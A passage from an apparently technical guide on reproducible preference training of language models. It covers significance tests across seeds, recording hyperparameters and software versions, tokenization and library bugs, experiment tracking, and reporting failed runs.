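The denominator is the standard error of the difference, so $t$ measures how many standard errors separate the two means. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 68.7 ± 0.5 with GRPO and 69.0 ± 0.4 with QLPO. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.25/3 + 0.16/3} = 0.37$, so $t$ is $0.3/0.37$, or about 0.8. Average length was 9,256 ± 1,076 tokens with GRPO and 6,753 ± 830 with QLPO, so the standard error is 785 and $t$ is about 3.2.

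With three runs per method, and assuming similar spreads, $t$ has to exceed 2.78 for the difference to be significant at the conventional 5% level. The same threshold, multiplied by the standard error, gives the 95% interval:

| Model and measure | QLPO compared with GRPO | 95% interval | Size of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, accuracy | +0.3 points | −0.7 to +1.3 | 0.8 |
| 7B, length | −2,503 tokens | −4,681 to −325 | 3.2 |
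| 3B, accuracy | +0.4 points | −1.1 to +1.9 | 0.8 |
| 3B, length | −1,024 tokens | −1,513 to −535 | 5.8 |

The evidence that QLPO shortens answers is good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. Although the reported reduction for the 7B model is 27%, the true saving could be anywhere from a few hundred tokens to more than four thousand.

The accuracy results do not show that QLPO is more accurate, and Chen and colleagues describe the differences as small compared with the variation between seeds. A small $t$ does not prove that the methods are equally accurate either. Because QLPO is supposed to shorten answers without harming them, the important figure is the lower end of the interval. It makes an accuracy loss of more than about 0.7 points unlikely for the 7B model, and more than about 1.1 points unlikely for the 3B model. Reporting only "no significant difference" would have left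 out this useful finding.

These standard deviations apply to five-benchmark averages for two of the five models in the paper. Chen and colleagues also attribute small accuracy drops on individual hard benchmarks to ordinary randomness in training. The largest drop, 1.5 points on OlympiadBench, occurred with a 30-billion-parameter model for which they don't report how much results varied between seeds. Their explanation may well be right, but the three-seed test can't confirm it.

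Averaging the five benchmark scores in the paper's main table gives exactly the three-seed means, after rounding, for both models, both methods and both measures. With a standard deviation of over a thousand tokens, a single run would hardly ever match a three-run average to the nearest token. The main table therefore probably contains three-seed averages for these two models, although this isn't stated in its caption or in the description of the experiments. It is unclear how many runs were used for the other three models in the table.

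### Comparing runs with the same seed

The calculation above treats the three GRPO runs and the three QLPO runs as independent. If both methods used the same seeds, comparing them seed by seed can be more precise, because some of the random variation affects both methods alike and cancels out.

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, printed the figures needed for such a comparison. They developed GAPO, a preference-training method that gives less weight to pairs whose ranking weakens sharply after a small change to the model's weights. They compared it with SimPO, a simplified relative of DPO that has no reference model. The scores are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, with a correction for the advantage of longer answers:

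| Training seed | SimPO | GAPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.44 | 33.89 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 30.88 | 34.34 | 3.46 |
| 3 | 33.01 | 35.30 | 2.29 |
| Mean ± SD | 31.44 ± 1.37 | 34.51 ± 0.72 | 3.07 ± 0.67 |

Both methods did best with seed 3 and worst with seed 1. The unpaired calculation treats this shared variation as noise and gives a $t$ of 3.4, with an interval for the gain from 0.6 to 5.6 points. The paired calculation uses only the last column and divides the mean gain by $0.67/\sqrt{3}$, which gives a $t$ of 7.9 and an interval from 1.4 to 4.7 points.

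Pairing narrows the interval less than the rise in $t$ would suggest, because three paired gains leave two degrees of freedom instead of four, which raises the threshold for $t$ from 2.78 to 4.30. Pairing is worthwhile only if the paired runs share enough random variation to make up for this.

Runs of two methods can differ in their randomness even when they use the same seed. For example, if one method makes an extra random draw before shuffling the data, the two runs will see the examples in different orders. Methods that train on a fixed set of preference pairs, such as DPO and SimPO, can share the same data order throughout training. In PPO, the two policies soon generate different responses, so the runs share less randomness. Researchers should therefore check that the per-seed differences between methods vary less than the separate scores, and choose between paired and unpaired tests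 before they see the results.

Readers can't make this comparison for QLPO from the published summary. If the lengths under the two methods were uncorrelated across seeds, the paired $t$ would stay at 3.2, below the stricter threshold of 4.30. If their correlation were 0.9, it would be about 8.9. Publishing the individual results, twelve for each measured quantity across the two models, would have let readers calculate the paired $t$ themselves.

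Zhao and colleagues also paired runs by seed. They used a language model to score, from 0 to 1, how well the reconstructed text answered questions about the original. Over five seeds, DPO raised the score by an average of 0.089 for questions about the general meaning (the standard deviation of the gains was 0.010) and 0.070 for questions about details (standard deviation 0.009). The corresponding intervals are about 0.077 to 0.101 and 0.059 to 0.081, so the gains are very unlikely to be due to luck with the seed. The gain was smallest on Wikipedia texts, where it also varied most between seeds relative to its size. This test used a 4-billion-parameter model reading its own activations, while the paper's headline gains come from reading larger models after several rounds of DPO.

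The GAPO experiments also show why a method should be tested with fresh seeds. Cho and colleagues used seed 42 while developing GAPO, and their main table gives its score with that seed, 35.7. The three later runs all scored lower, averaging 34.5. Developers who repeatedly adjust a method while watching one seed can fit it to chance results from that seed, even if they never deliberately pick the best run. The later runs are therefore better evidence of GAPO's performance, and Cho and colleagues were right to report seed 42 separately.

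Measuring the spread between seeds also helps readers judge single-run results elsewhere in the same paper. In a test of whether longer training explained GAPO's advantage, a second pass through the data raised SimPO's score from 32.1 to 33.0. One of the three single-pass SimPO runs, which differed only in their seeds, had also reached 33.0.

### Choosing the number of seeds and fixing it in advance

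Three seeds are much better than one, but an estimate of the spread from three runs is itself very rough. The table gives some standard results for normally distributed scores, and in the last column for runs that either succeed or fail:

| Number of seeds | 95% interval around the mean | Plausible range for the true SD | Failure rate still plausible after no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.5 SD | 0.5 to 6.3 times the measured SD | Up to 63% |
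| 5 | ± 1.2 SD | 0.6 to 2.9 times | Up to 45% |
| 10 | ± 0.7 SD | 0.7 to 1.8 times | Up to 26% |

For paired comparisons, "SD" in the second column is the standard deviation of the gains. Going from three seeds to five halves the interval, and each additional seed narrows it by less. Five can still be too few for an unstable algorithm. Henderson and colleagues found in 2017 that two groups of five runs, differing only in their seeds, looked like different methods.

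The right number of seeds depends on the smallest difference that would matter. A team can run a small pilot, measure the standard deviation, and calculate how many seeds it needs to detect that difference. For example, QLPO and GRPO differed by 0.3 points of accuracy on the 7B model. If that difference and the measured spreads were exactly right, researchers would need about 36 training runs per method for an 80% chance of a significant result in an unpaired test. Few teams would do that many runs to establish so small a difference, nor should they. It makes more sense to decide beforehand what loss would be unacceptable, say one point, and run enough seeds to rule it out.

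Researchers should write down the number of seeds and their values before the main runs begin. If they keep adding seeds and retesting until the difference becomes significant, each test is another chance of a false positive, and the false positive rate rises above the usual 5%. If they add seeds because the first result was unclear, they can report results for both the original set and the enlarged one. They should exclude from the final average any pilot runs that influenced a choice about the method.

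The plan also needs a rule for failed runs. A crash caused by a hardware fault is a good reason to rerun the same seed, but if the policy collapses into empty or run-together text, the collapse is a result of the method. Replacing that seed with a luckier one would make the method look more reliable than it is. Huang and colleagues kept their two failed runs in the published list, with checkpoints and logs, so others can examine what went wrong.

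## Recording hyperparameters, data processing and software versions

Two runs with the same seed are comparable only if they also share a configuration. Developers choose some settings deliberately and inherit the rest from a library's defaults or an older script. Papers usually list the deliberate choices in a hyperparameter table. The inherited settings can matter just as much because they determine where the model's text begins and ends, how an unfinished answer is scored, and sometimes which examples are used in training.

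### Settings for each training stage

Huang and colleagues printed one table per stage for the Reddit summarization experiment. Every stage used AdamW, a standard optimizer, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and an ε of 10⁻⁵, a small constant that prevents division by numbers close to zero. The other shared settings varied:

| Setting | SFT | Reward model | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 116,722 summaries, one pass | 92,858 pairs, one pass | 92,858 pairs, one pass | 1,000,000 sampled summaries |
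| Batch size | 128 | 64 | 64 | 512 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Cosine | Cosine | Cosine | Linear |
| $\beta$ | None | None | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A poorly chosen learning rate can harm a model at any stage of training. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) reports two SFT runs of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematical data. The run with a learning rate ten times lower, twice the batch size and a different schedule had an average benchmark score of 48.3, compared with 53.8 for the other run. In the code repository for *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) warn that a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ in preference training can leave a model writing incoherent or endlessly repetitive text. They recommend trying rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶.

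But 10⁻⁵ is a normal learning rate for training adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a model whose original weights stay frozen. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a documentation page for its open-source training library TRL, suggests about that value. Readers therefore need to know which weights the rate applied to.

Batch size determines how many updates a fixed dataset provides. The SFT stage took about 912 updates and reward model training about 1,451. Doubling the batch size would halve those counts, so a replication on different hardware should keep the total batch size the same, not the batch size per processor. The schedule lowers the learning rate as training proceeds, so the planned length of the run is also a setting. A checkpoint from halfway through a long run was trained at higher learning rates than the final checkpoint of a run planned to be half as long.

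The number of passes over the data matters most for the reward model, which can memorize a small set of labels. For this reason, OpenAI used a single pass in its 2019 work, which had only about 5,000 labels for one task. A policy trained against an overfitted reward model learns to satisfy the quirks of those labels.

PPO has several settings of its own:

| PPO setting | Value | Effect of changing it |
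|---|---|---|
| Update passes per batch | 4 | More passes take the policy further from the one that wrote the summaries |
| Mini-batches per pass | 1 | More mini-batches give more updates, each from less data |
| Policy clipping range | 0.2 | A wider range permits larger jumps in token probabilities |
| Value clipping range | 0.2 | A narrower range slows the value model's corrections |
| Value-loss weight | 0.1 | A higher weight gives the value model's errors more influence on the update |
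| Discount factor $\gamma$ | 1.0 | At 0.99, the final score would lose about 40% of its weight at the first of 53 tokens |
| Advantage parameter $\lambda$ | 0.95 | A lower value relies more on the value model's predictions |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | A higher temperature gives more varied summaries |

*Delve into PPO* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) identified constraints on the policy as the key to stable training, so $\beta$ and the policy clipping range are especially important to record. A single value of $\beta$ may not be enough. OpenAI's 2019 program started $\beta$ at 0.15 and adjusted it throughout training to keep the KL divergence near a target of 6, so a run with $\beta$ fixed at 0.15 would be a different experiment.

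In DPO, the meaning of $\beta$ also depends on the loss. Meng and colleagues used values of 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, 40 to 50 times the value in the Reddit experiment, but SimPO averages log-probabilities over the tokens of a response while DPO sums them. An older edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation lists another loss, IPO, for which a smaller $\beta$ means a *larger* target gap between the two responses. The same field in TRL's configuration sets $\beta$ for all of these losses, so readers can't interpret "$\beta = 0.1$" without knowing the loss type.

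### Where a text begins and ends

A language model stops writing when it produces an end-of-sequence token. It learns to produce this token because developers put it at the end of every training response. When the training program calculates the loss, it ignores padding, the filler that makes texts the same length.

Many scripts use the same token for padding and for marking the end of a response. If the program finds padding by looking for that token, it also ignores the real end of each response. The model then gets no training signal for stopping, and Huang and colleagues warn that it will often keep writing. They used a separate padding token, and their final models learned to stop. TRL still uses the end token for padding when a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has no padding token. This is harmless if the code identifies padding by position, but readers can't tell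 from a hyperparameter table which method a program uses.

The same confusion can corrupt the reward. A reward model outputs a score at every token, but its training adjusts only the score at the end token. The program in the Reddit experiment located the end token by finding the first padding token and moving back one place. If the same token served as both padding and end token, the search would stop at the end token, and the program would use the score at the last word or punctuation mark instead. In one published example, the score was 0.65 at the end token, 0.24 at the question mark before it and −1.83 at the word before that. An error of one or two places would change the reward substantially without causing a crash.

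Truncation can also remove text that matters. Each Reddit prompt was limited to 512 tokens and ended with "TL;DR:", the cue for a summary. One prompt was 519 tokens long. Cutting the last seven tokens would have removed the cue, so the program dropped the post's whole last paragraph instead, leaving 449 tokens.

For DPO, the token limit usually covers the prompt and response together. Another edition of *DPO Trainer* lists a default limit of 1,024 tokens and a rule that keeps the start of the text, so a long response loses its ending, including the end token. EasyDeL, a different training library, keeps the end by default, so a long conversation loses its opening. Two teams could therefore use the same pairs and limit and still train on different text. Reporting how many pairs exceeded the limit would show whether the truncation rule mattered.

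A limit in tokens also depends on the tokenizer. The human summaries in the Reddit data had at most 48 tokens under GPT-2's tokenizer but up to 53 under Pythia's, so the new policy's responses were 53 tokens long. Longer summaries won more often in the evaluation, so allowing 100 tokens might have raised the win rate without making the model better at choosing what to include.

Chat templates add text that is not in the dataset. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026), which trained a shopping agent from recorded sessions, found that the standard Qwen3-4B template produced sequences that differed from the recorded ones by about twenty tokens. The template also removed end markers from earlier replies, which caused a TRL component to misplace the boundary between trained and ignored text. The researchers replaced both the template and the component with a separate package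 and reported its version number. Printing one fully tokenized example, with every token that counts towards the loss marked, would help readers catch either fault.

### How a score becomes a training signal

The program may shift, rescale or replace the reward model's scores before they reach the policy. Papers often describe this step only as "normalization", which can refer to different operations. In OpenAI's 2019 work, it meant adjusting the rewards to have a mean of zero and a variance of one, while in the 2020 summarization work it meant only shifting them so that the human summaries had an average score of zero.

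Rescaling the rewards changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. Halving every reward while keeping $\beta$ fixed doubles the penalty's relative weight. In the Reddit experiment, the 6.9-billion-parameter model's rewards had a standard deviation of about 1.9 on validation data. Dividing the rewards by that standard deviation and leaving $\beta$ at 0.05 would have had the same effect on the best policy as raising $\beta$ to about 0.096.

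Whitening is a related operation that divides each batch's rewards by their standard deviation during training, so the scale depends on the other responses in the batch. When Huang and colleagues turned on reward whitening, the summaries became shorter and won less often. At equal lengths, the models with and without whitening performed about equally well. If a paper left out this setting, the difference in win rate could easily be attributed to something else.

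The reward model never learned to score summaries without an end token, so its scores for them aren't meaningful. Programs in this line of work give these summaries a fixed reward of −1 instead, which is meant to teach the policy to finish in time. But −1 is a penalty only if complete summaries score higher. The small SFT model's summary of the post about the friend was complete and still scored −3.42, so an unfinished summary would have received a higher reward. The offset matters because average rewards varied widely between reward models trained with different seeds. Without normalization, the same −1 could be a harsh penalty under one reward model and a bonus under another.

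The sampling settings also have to match the training calculation. At a temperature of 0.7, the program divides the model's raw outputs by 0.7 before turning them into probabilities, which favors likely tokens more strongly. The training step should do the same division when it calculates each sampled token's probability. In their earlier rebuild of OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues found in an informal test that skipping this division made the KL divergence rise too fast and performance get worse. Dropout needs similar care. The shopping-agent team turned it on for training but found in a practice run that it was also active while the model generated its own training data.

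### Which model serves as the reference

TRL users can supply the reference model for DPO. If they don't, the current version uses the policy as it was before DPO began, which is usually what they want.

Adapters make it harder to tell which reference model a DPO run used. Hugging Face's older documentation describes saving memory by temporarily switching off the adapter to recover the reference model. This works if the developers have first merged the SFT adapter into the main weights and added a new one for DPO. If they keep training the SFT adapter instead, switching it off gives the pretrained model without any SFT. The loss would still fall and the hyperparameter table would look correct, so the mistake could go unnoticed. Another option updates the reference model during training. The record should therefore include the reference model's name and exact version, how the program obtained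 it, and whether it stayed fixed.

The first logged loss offers a quick check. With a correct reference it should be 0.69, and a clearly different value means that something is wrong with the reference, the dropout setting or the loss. (This test can't detect a wrong starting model that serves as both policy and reference.)

### When a paper and its code disagree

Even a carefully written paper can differ from the code that produced its results. For example, OpenAI's code has a square root in the formula for the reward layer's initial weights, but the 2020 paper by Stiennon and colleagues gives the formula without it, as $\mathcal{N}(0, 1/(d+1))$. Huang and colleagues called this a minor typo.

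For a model width $d$ of 4,096, the code gives a standard deviation of about 0.0156. If the $1/(d+1)$ printed in the paper is also a standard deviation, it is about 0.00024, which is 64 times smaller, and all rewards would start out nearly equal. But many statisticians put the *variance* in the second position of this notation. A variance of $1/(d+1)$ is a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, so the paper and the code may agree. Someone working from the paper alone would still have had to guess which was meant, and could have been wrong by a factor of 64.

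Other gaps required more guesswork. The new team inferred from the number of PPO episodes that OpenAI's program had reused and reshuffled the training posts. They also inferred the −1 for unfinished summaries, partly from OpenAI's earlier code.

When the two conflict, the code is better evidence of what happened, provided the released version is the one that ran. Authors can identify the version that ran by giving its commit hash, a long identifier that the version-control program Git calculates from the exact state of the files. A link to a repository's main page is much weaker evidence, because the repository's contents can change later.

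### Software versions as settings

Two libraries can implement the same named method differently. OpenAI's 2019 program used the Adam optimizer in TensorFlow, and its successor used Adam in PyTorch. Both have a setting ε, but PyTorch in effect multiplies it by $\sqrt{1-\beta_2^t}$, where $t$ is the number of updates so far and $\beta_2$ is another Adam setting, normally 0.999. At the first update this makes ε about 32 times smaller, so weights with small gradients move much further than in TensorFlow.

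Huang and colleagues compared PyTorch's and TensorFlow's versions of Adam on identical prompts, responses and rewards. After two epochs, the approximate KL divergence was about six times as high with PyTorch's Adam, and PPO clipped token probabilities 4.4 times as often. A custom version with TensorFlow's formula nearly matched the original. The difference hardly affected the final performance of the small GPT-2 model, but the largest GPT-2 model showed sharp spikes in KL divergence. Some other differences between the libraries were trivial. For example, their default variance formulas give noticeably different results only for very small batches.

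A tokenizer can change while keeping the same name. The released SimPO models based on Llama 3 use Meta's original Llama 3 tokenizer. Meng and colleagues found that the updated version, when used with the inference engine vLLM, occasionally puts two start tokens before a prompt instead of one, which can change evaluation results. This typically happens when the chat template inserts a start token and the tokenizer then adds its own. The prompt looks normal to a person, but the model receives an opening unlike those in its training data. Meng and colleagues advise users of their evaluation templates to keep the older tokenizer. Printing the first few token IDs shows whether the start token is duplicated.

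Defaults also affect the numerical precision of training. TRL's DPO trainer loads the weights in 32-bit precision if a developer gives it a model's name. If the developer instead loads the model first with version 5 of Transformers, Hugging Face's general model library, the model's configuration file sets the precision, often to bfloat16. Near 0.01, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00006 apart, so an update of 0.000001, typical for a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, would leave a weight of that size unchanged unless the optimizer kept a more precise copy. Two scripts with the same hyperparameters could therefore change very different numbers of weights.

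Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* acknowledges that renaming an argument or changing a default immediately affects other projects built on the library, which had three million downloads a month. For example, the `rpo_alpha` option, which mixed an SFT loss into DPO, was due to be replaced by two other settings in version 0.29.0. An old configuration file may therefore need to be converted before it works with a newer version.

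When a batch is too large for memory, a training program splits it into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then makes one update. In September 2024, a change to DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, introduced a bug into this procedure for users who had moved the optimizer to the computer's main memory. Only the gradients from the first micro-batch reached the optimizer. With eight micro-batches of eight examples each, the update would use only eight of the 64 examples.

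Limozin and colleagues found the error and submitted a fix, which DeepSpeed has adopted. They also found that OpenRLHF, a training library that uses DeepSpeed, averaged the loss incorrectly, giving short micro-batches as much weight as long ones. They measured both errors in SFT on mathematical problems, with three seeds for each version:

| Version of the SFT program | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
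| Both errors present | 48.3 ± 0.8 |
| Loss averaging fixed | 49.1 ± 0.9 |
| Optimizer fixed | 53.4 ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 ± 0.2 |
| Independent implementation | 53.8 ± 0.1 |

The errors lowered the score by 5.7 points, several times the spread between seeds. Running more seeds would only have estimated the lowered score more precisely. A comparison with a separate implementation exposed the errors. Reinforcement learning from the faulty SFT checkpoint also started and ended with lower rewards.

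These experiments rewarded correct answers and did not include DPO. But TRL can run on the affected DeepSpeed code, so a DPO run with the optimizer in main memory and several micro-batches per update would have lost gradients in the same way. The size of the effect on a win rate is unknown. Readers need the DeepSpeed version, the location of the optimizer and the number of micro-batches per update to judge whether an old result is at risk, but few hyperparameter tables include all three.

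*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes another bug, in TRL's GRPO code. With one option, the code corrected the KL penalty using an average over the whole response when it should have used a separate value for each token. The configuration file would be identical before and after the fix, so only the library version would distinguish the runs.

### A configuration file for one DPO run

The following file describes a DPO run on a public model and dataset used in Hugging Face's documentation. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, already follows instructions, so it can serve as both the starting policy and the reference. The hyperparameters are illustrative. `FILL` marks a value that the launch script must look up, because readers could mistake an invented hash for the record of a real run.

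```yaml
run:
  id: dpo-qwen3-0.6b-seed42
  code_commit: FILL             # full Git hash
  uncommitted_changes: false
  training_seed: 42
  data_order_seed: 42

policy:
  model: Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B
  revision: FILL                # full hash of the model files
  trained_weights: all          # no adapters
  weight_precision: float32
  compute_precision: bfloat16
  dropout: 0.0

reference:
  model: Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B
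  revision: FILL                # must match the policy
  updated_during_training: false

tokenizer:
  name: Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B
  revision: FILL
  chat_template_sha256: FILL
  end_token_id: 151645
  padding_token_id: 151643      # differs from the end token
  padding_side: left

data:
  dataset: trl-lib/ultrafeedback_binarized
  revision: FILL                # full hash of the dataset files
  split: train
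  filters: none
  max_length: 1024              # prompt and response together
  truncate_from: end
  truncated_pairs: FILL         # counted before training

training:
  method: dpo
  loss_type: sigmoid
  beta: 0.1
  label_smoothing: 0.0
  epochs: 1
  optimizer: adamw_torch
  learning_rate: 1.0e-6
  adam_betas: [0.9, 0.999]
  adam_epsilon: 1.0e-8
  weight_decay: 0.0
  max_gradient_norm: 1.0
  schedule: linear
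  warmup_steps: 0
  gpus: 8
  micro_batch_per_gpu: 4
  micro_batches_per_update: 2
  total_batch: 64               # 8 x 4 x 2
  gradient_checkpointing: true
  optimizer_in_main_memory: false
  checkpoint_rule: last step

software:
  trl: 1.10.0
  trl_commit: FILL
  package_lock_sha256: FILL     # exact version of every package
  container_digest: FILL
  gpu_model: FILL
  gpu_driver: FILL
```

The command `git rev-parse HEAD` prints the hash of the training code. A few lines of Python retrieve the hashes of the current model and dataset:

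```python
from huggingface_hub import HfApi

api = HfApi()
model_hash = api.model_info("Qwen/Qwen3-0.6B").sha
data_hash = api.dataset_info("trl-lib/ultrafeedback_binarized").sha
```

The script should then pass these hashes to the functions that load the policy, reference, tokenizer and dataset. Otherwise, they may load newer versions than the ones recorded. The script should also not start if any `FILL` remains or the code has uncommitted changes.

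Once the libraries have applied their defaults, the program should save all the resulting settings beside the configuration file, including those the developer didn't set. A separate note can give the number of configurations tried before this one. Because the configuration file is plain text, a reader can compare two runs line by line. If their win rates differ and the only changed line is the tokenizer's revision, the reader can check that first. The run manifests in *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a guide to failed training runs, also allow line-by-line comparison.

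## Tracking experiments so that each number leads back to its run

A configuration file records what a run was supposed to do. Readers also need the run's metrics, sample outputs and checkpoint, filed under one identifier, to find out what happened and which reported numbers came from the run. Most teams collect these with an experiment tracker, which the training script calls while it runs. With consistent tracking, a win rate in a table has provenance, meaning a recorded path back to the evaluation, checkpoint and training run that produced it.

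### What a tracker stores, and when

When a run starts, the tracker assigns it an identifier and saves the configuration. During training, the script sends metrics to the tracker every few steps. At the end, the script saves the final checkpoint, or at least its location and hash, along with some sample outputs. Weights & Biases' *Experiments overview*, the introduction to a widely used commercial tracker, lists metrics, hyperparameters, system metrics and model artifacts (saved files) as things to log.

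The configuration saved at launch can become outdated during a long run, so a tracker should log every change of settings with its step number. Marin, an open project for building language models, reports several such changes in its retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model. The team tightened the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2 after about 56,400 steps and changed the batch size twice as the available hardware changed. It also accidentally switched off another safeguard for a few thousand steps, shortly before training became unstable.

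Sample outputs are easy to leave out, but they can reveal faults that an average would hide. By default, the trainer in Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* documentation prints a table of prompts, responses and scores ten times during a run. In the Reddit experiment, Huang and colleagues found the run-together text by reading samples, and link to run `6qn2rlaq`, where anyone can see it.

### Curves that reveal failures

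| Curve | Warning sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Rises while the samples get worse | The policy is exploiting the reward model |
| KL divergence | Climbs steeply | The policy is moving far from the reference |
| KL divergence | Average stays below zero | Sampling and training use different probabilities |
| Ratio of new to old token probabilities | Average far from 1 | The updates are too large |
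| Response length | Many responses reach the token limit | The model has not learned to stop, or the reward favors length |
| DPO chosen and rejected rewards | Both fall | Preferred responses are becoming less probable |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | Falls while training accuracy rises | The model is memorizing the training pairs |

Hugging Face advises PPO users that the penalized reward should keep going up if training works as intended. A falling curve is therefore a bad sign, but a rising curve is only weak evidence that training is working. The penalized reward looked fine in the two runs that collapsed in the Reddit experiment, but their KL curves clearly showed a problem. In the worse run, the KL divergence was about 85 over at most 53 tokens, so the policy typically gave each token it chose about five times the probability that the SFT model did.

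A true KL divergence can't be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can fall below zero by chance. Hugging Face recommends checking that the average stays positive and not too large. An average that stays negative suggests a mismatch between sampling and training, such as a sampling temperature that the training calculation ignores.

Response length helps explain the other curves. The KL curve in the Reddit experiment sums the divergence over all tokens, so longer summaries tend to raise it. One of the two entropy curves in TRL is also a sum over the response. Entropy measures how uncertain a model is about its next token, but doubling the length roughly doubles this sum even if the model is no less certain. TRL also counts end tokens to estimate how many responses are complete. If the program keeps sampling after the first end token, one response can contain several, so it is safer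 to count the responses that contain at least one.

Length also affects the final win rate, and PPO's summaries were generally longer than SFT's. Because Huang and colleagues had the length and verdict for each summary, they could compare the two methods at similar lengths, and PPO was still ahead. They could not have done this with a log of only the average win rate.

For DPO, TRL logs the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, the margin between them, and the accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward. According to Hugging Face, DPO usually widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely, not by making preferred ones more likely. Suppose the average chosen reward falls to −1 and the average rejected reward to −3. The margin of 2 looks healthy, and accuracy may be high. But the implicit reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio,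 so at $\beta = 0.05$ a reward of −1 means a log-ratio of −20. Over a thirty-token preferred response, the model has roughly halved the probability of each token on average. At $\beta = 0.5$, the same reward would mean a fall of about 6% per token. Logging the log-probabilities as well lets readers see the change without looking up $\beta$.

Accuracy on held-out pairs is useful for both reward models and DPO, and it is more informative when split by source. The smallest reward model in the Reddit experiment agreed with human labelers on 51% of one batch of validation pairs and 77% of another. It agreed with GPT-3.5, the judge in the later evaluation, on only about 40% of pairs, while the two larger reward models agreed with it on 73% and 77%. A team that logged agreement with GPT-3.5 before starting PPO would have known that the smallest model's reward and the final evaluation favored different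 summaries.

### From launching a run to filling a table cell

The identifier has to pass from one program to the next without anyone retyping it:

1. The launch script registers the run before it loads the model, so that even an immediate crash leaves a record. It saves the configuration and the code's commit hash under the new identifier.
2. The training program logs the curves and, at regular intervals, the model's responses to the same few prompts.
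3. When training ends, the program records the checkpoint's hash and a status, such as finished, crashed or stopped by a person, with the reason.
4. The evaluation program starts a run of its own, with the checkpoint hash as an input. It saves every response and verdict, along with the judge's version and prompt.
5. A script reads the win rate from the evaluation run and writes the table cell together with both run identifiers.

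The last step prevents copying errors, and it makes automatic checks possible later.

A PPO test in Hugging Face's documentation comes close to this standard. The developers give the launch command, the checkpoint and a public tracked run, `dd2o3g35`. They also give a command for redrawing the training curves from the tracker's data. The trained 1-billion-parameter model has a "preferred rate" of 64.7%, compared with 33.0% for the SFT model, with GPT-4o mini as judge. This is a provenance record for the 64.7%, using only what the documentation provides:

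```yaml
value: 64.7                     # percent
checkpoint: trl-lib/ppo_tldr
checkpoint_revision: MISSING
training_run: huggingface/trl/dd2o3g35
sft_model: cleanrl/EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__sft__tldr
sft_seed: MISSING
reward_model: cleanrl/EleutherAI_pythia-1b-deduped__reward__tldr
reward_model_seed: MISSING
evaluation_run: MISSING
compared_with: MISSING
judge: GPT-4o mini
judge_version: MISSING
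judge_prompt: MISSING
number_of_prompts: MISSING
```

A cell in a results table could read "64.7 (dd2o3g35)", which would be enough to find the training run. The SFT and reward models come from the Reddit experiment, which produced four of each at this size, and the launch command doesn't specify which ones the run used. The tracked configuration may fill some of these gaps.

Most of the missing information is about the evaluation. The two percentages add up to 97.7, so they could come from a direct comparison between the models, with a few ties. They could also come from two separate comparisons with human-written summaries. A link to the evaluation run would show which is correct.

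### What open projects publish

Huang and colleagues' public list of runs covers SFT, reward modeling and PPO, but has no entries for the DPO models. Readers therefore can't use the list to trace the paper's DPO curves to individual runs, although the comparison between DPO and explicit reward models depends on those curves.

Tülu 3, a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI that includes DPO, comes with its data, training code and evaluation code. The institute's OLMo language models also meet Marin's definition of open source, which requires public weights, training code and training data. These releases let others retrain and examine the models. But someone checking a table cell also needs to know which run produced it, and the released code may not show that.

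Marin's public materials include its experiments, hyperparameters and training logs, according to Kilaru and Hall's *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (2025). Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) adds that "every experimental detour" is public. For Delphi, a set of Marin models used to study scaling, the team released the data behind every figure in its blog post. Each row of this data links to its Weights & Biases run, according to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a hosted copy of the model description. This is the simplest arrangement to imitate because it adds only one column to a data file. Most of Marin's published examples concern pretraining, and the 32-billion-parameter model had no RLHF version when the team wrote its retrospective, but the same column would work in a table of win rates.

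### Failed and abandoned runs

The Marin retrospective also shows why failed runs belong in the record. After 80,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's loss began to spike uncontrollably. The team first rebuilt the optimizer's internal state, which helped for a few thousand steps. It then tried a different optimizer, but the loss eventually rose again. Only changing the model's attention layers solved the problem. Marin gives each attempt its own experiment number and a link to its data, so developers who run into similar spikes can see what the team tried and for how long.

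Leaving out such attempts understates the training done to produce the final model. The official total of 6.437 trillion training tokens excludes the short restarts and an abandoned final phase of 1.074 trillion tokens, which alone would add about 17%. Anyone planning a similar project would need a total that includes them.

In preference training, missing runs can also distort the result. Suppose a team launches eight PPO runs, stops three early because their rewards look poor, and reports the average win rate of the rest as a "mean over five seeds". That label is accurate, but the average reflects both PPO and the team's choice to discard runs with poor early rewards. A replication that lets every run finish could get a lower average and a wider spread. If the log includes all eight runs and the reason for each stop, readers can see the selection, and the team can report it as part of the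 method.

Researchers should keep the partial curves and samples from aborted runs, because the word "crashed" alone doesn't show whether the hardware failed or the policy collapsed.

### Registering an experiment before running it

A complete log can show which runs a team did, but not which result they expected. Researchers can still look through forty metrics afterwards and present the one that improved as the purpose of the experiment. They can prevent this by publishing the hypothesis and the main metric before training begins.

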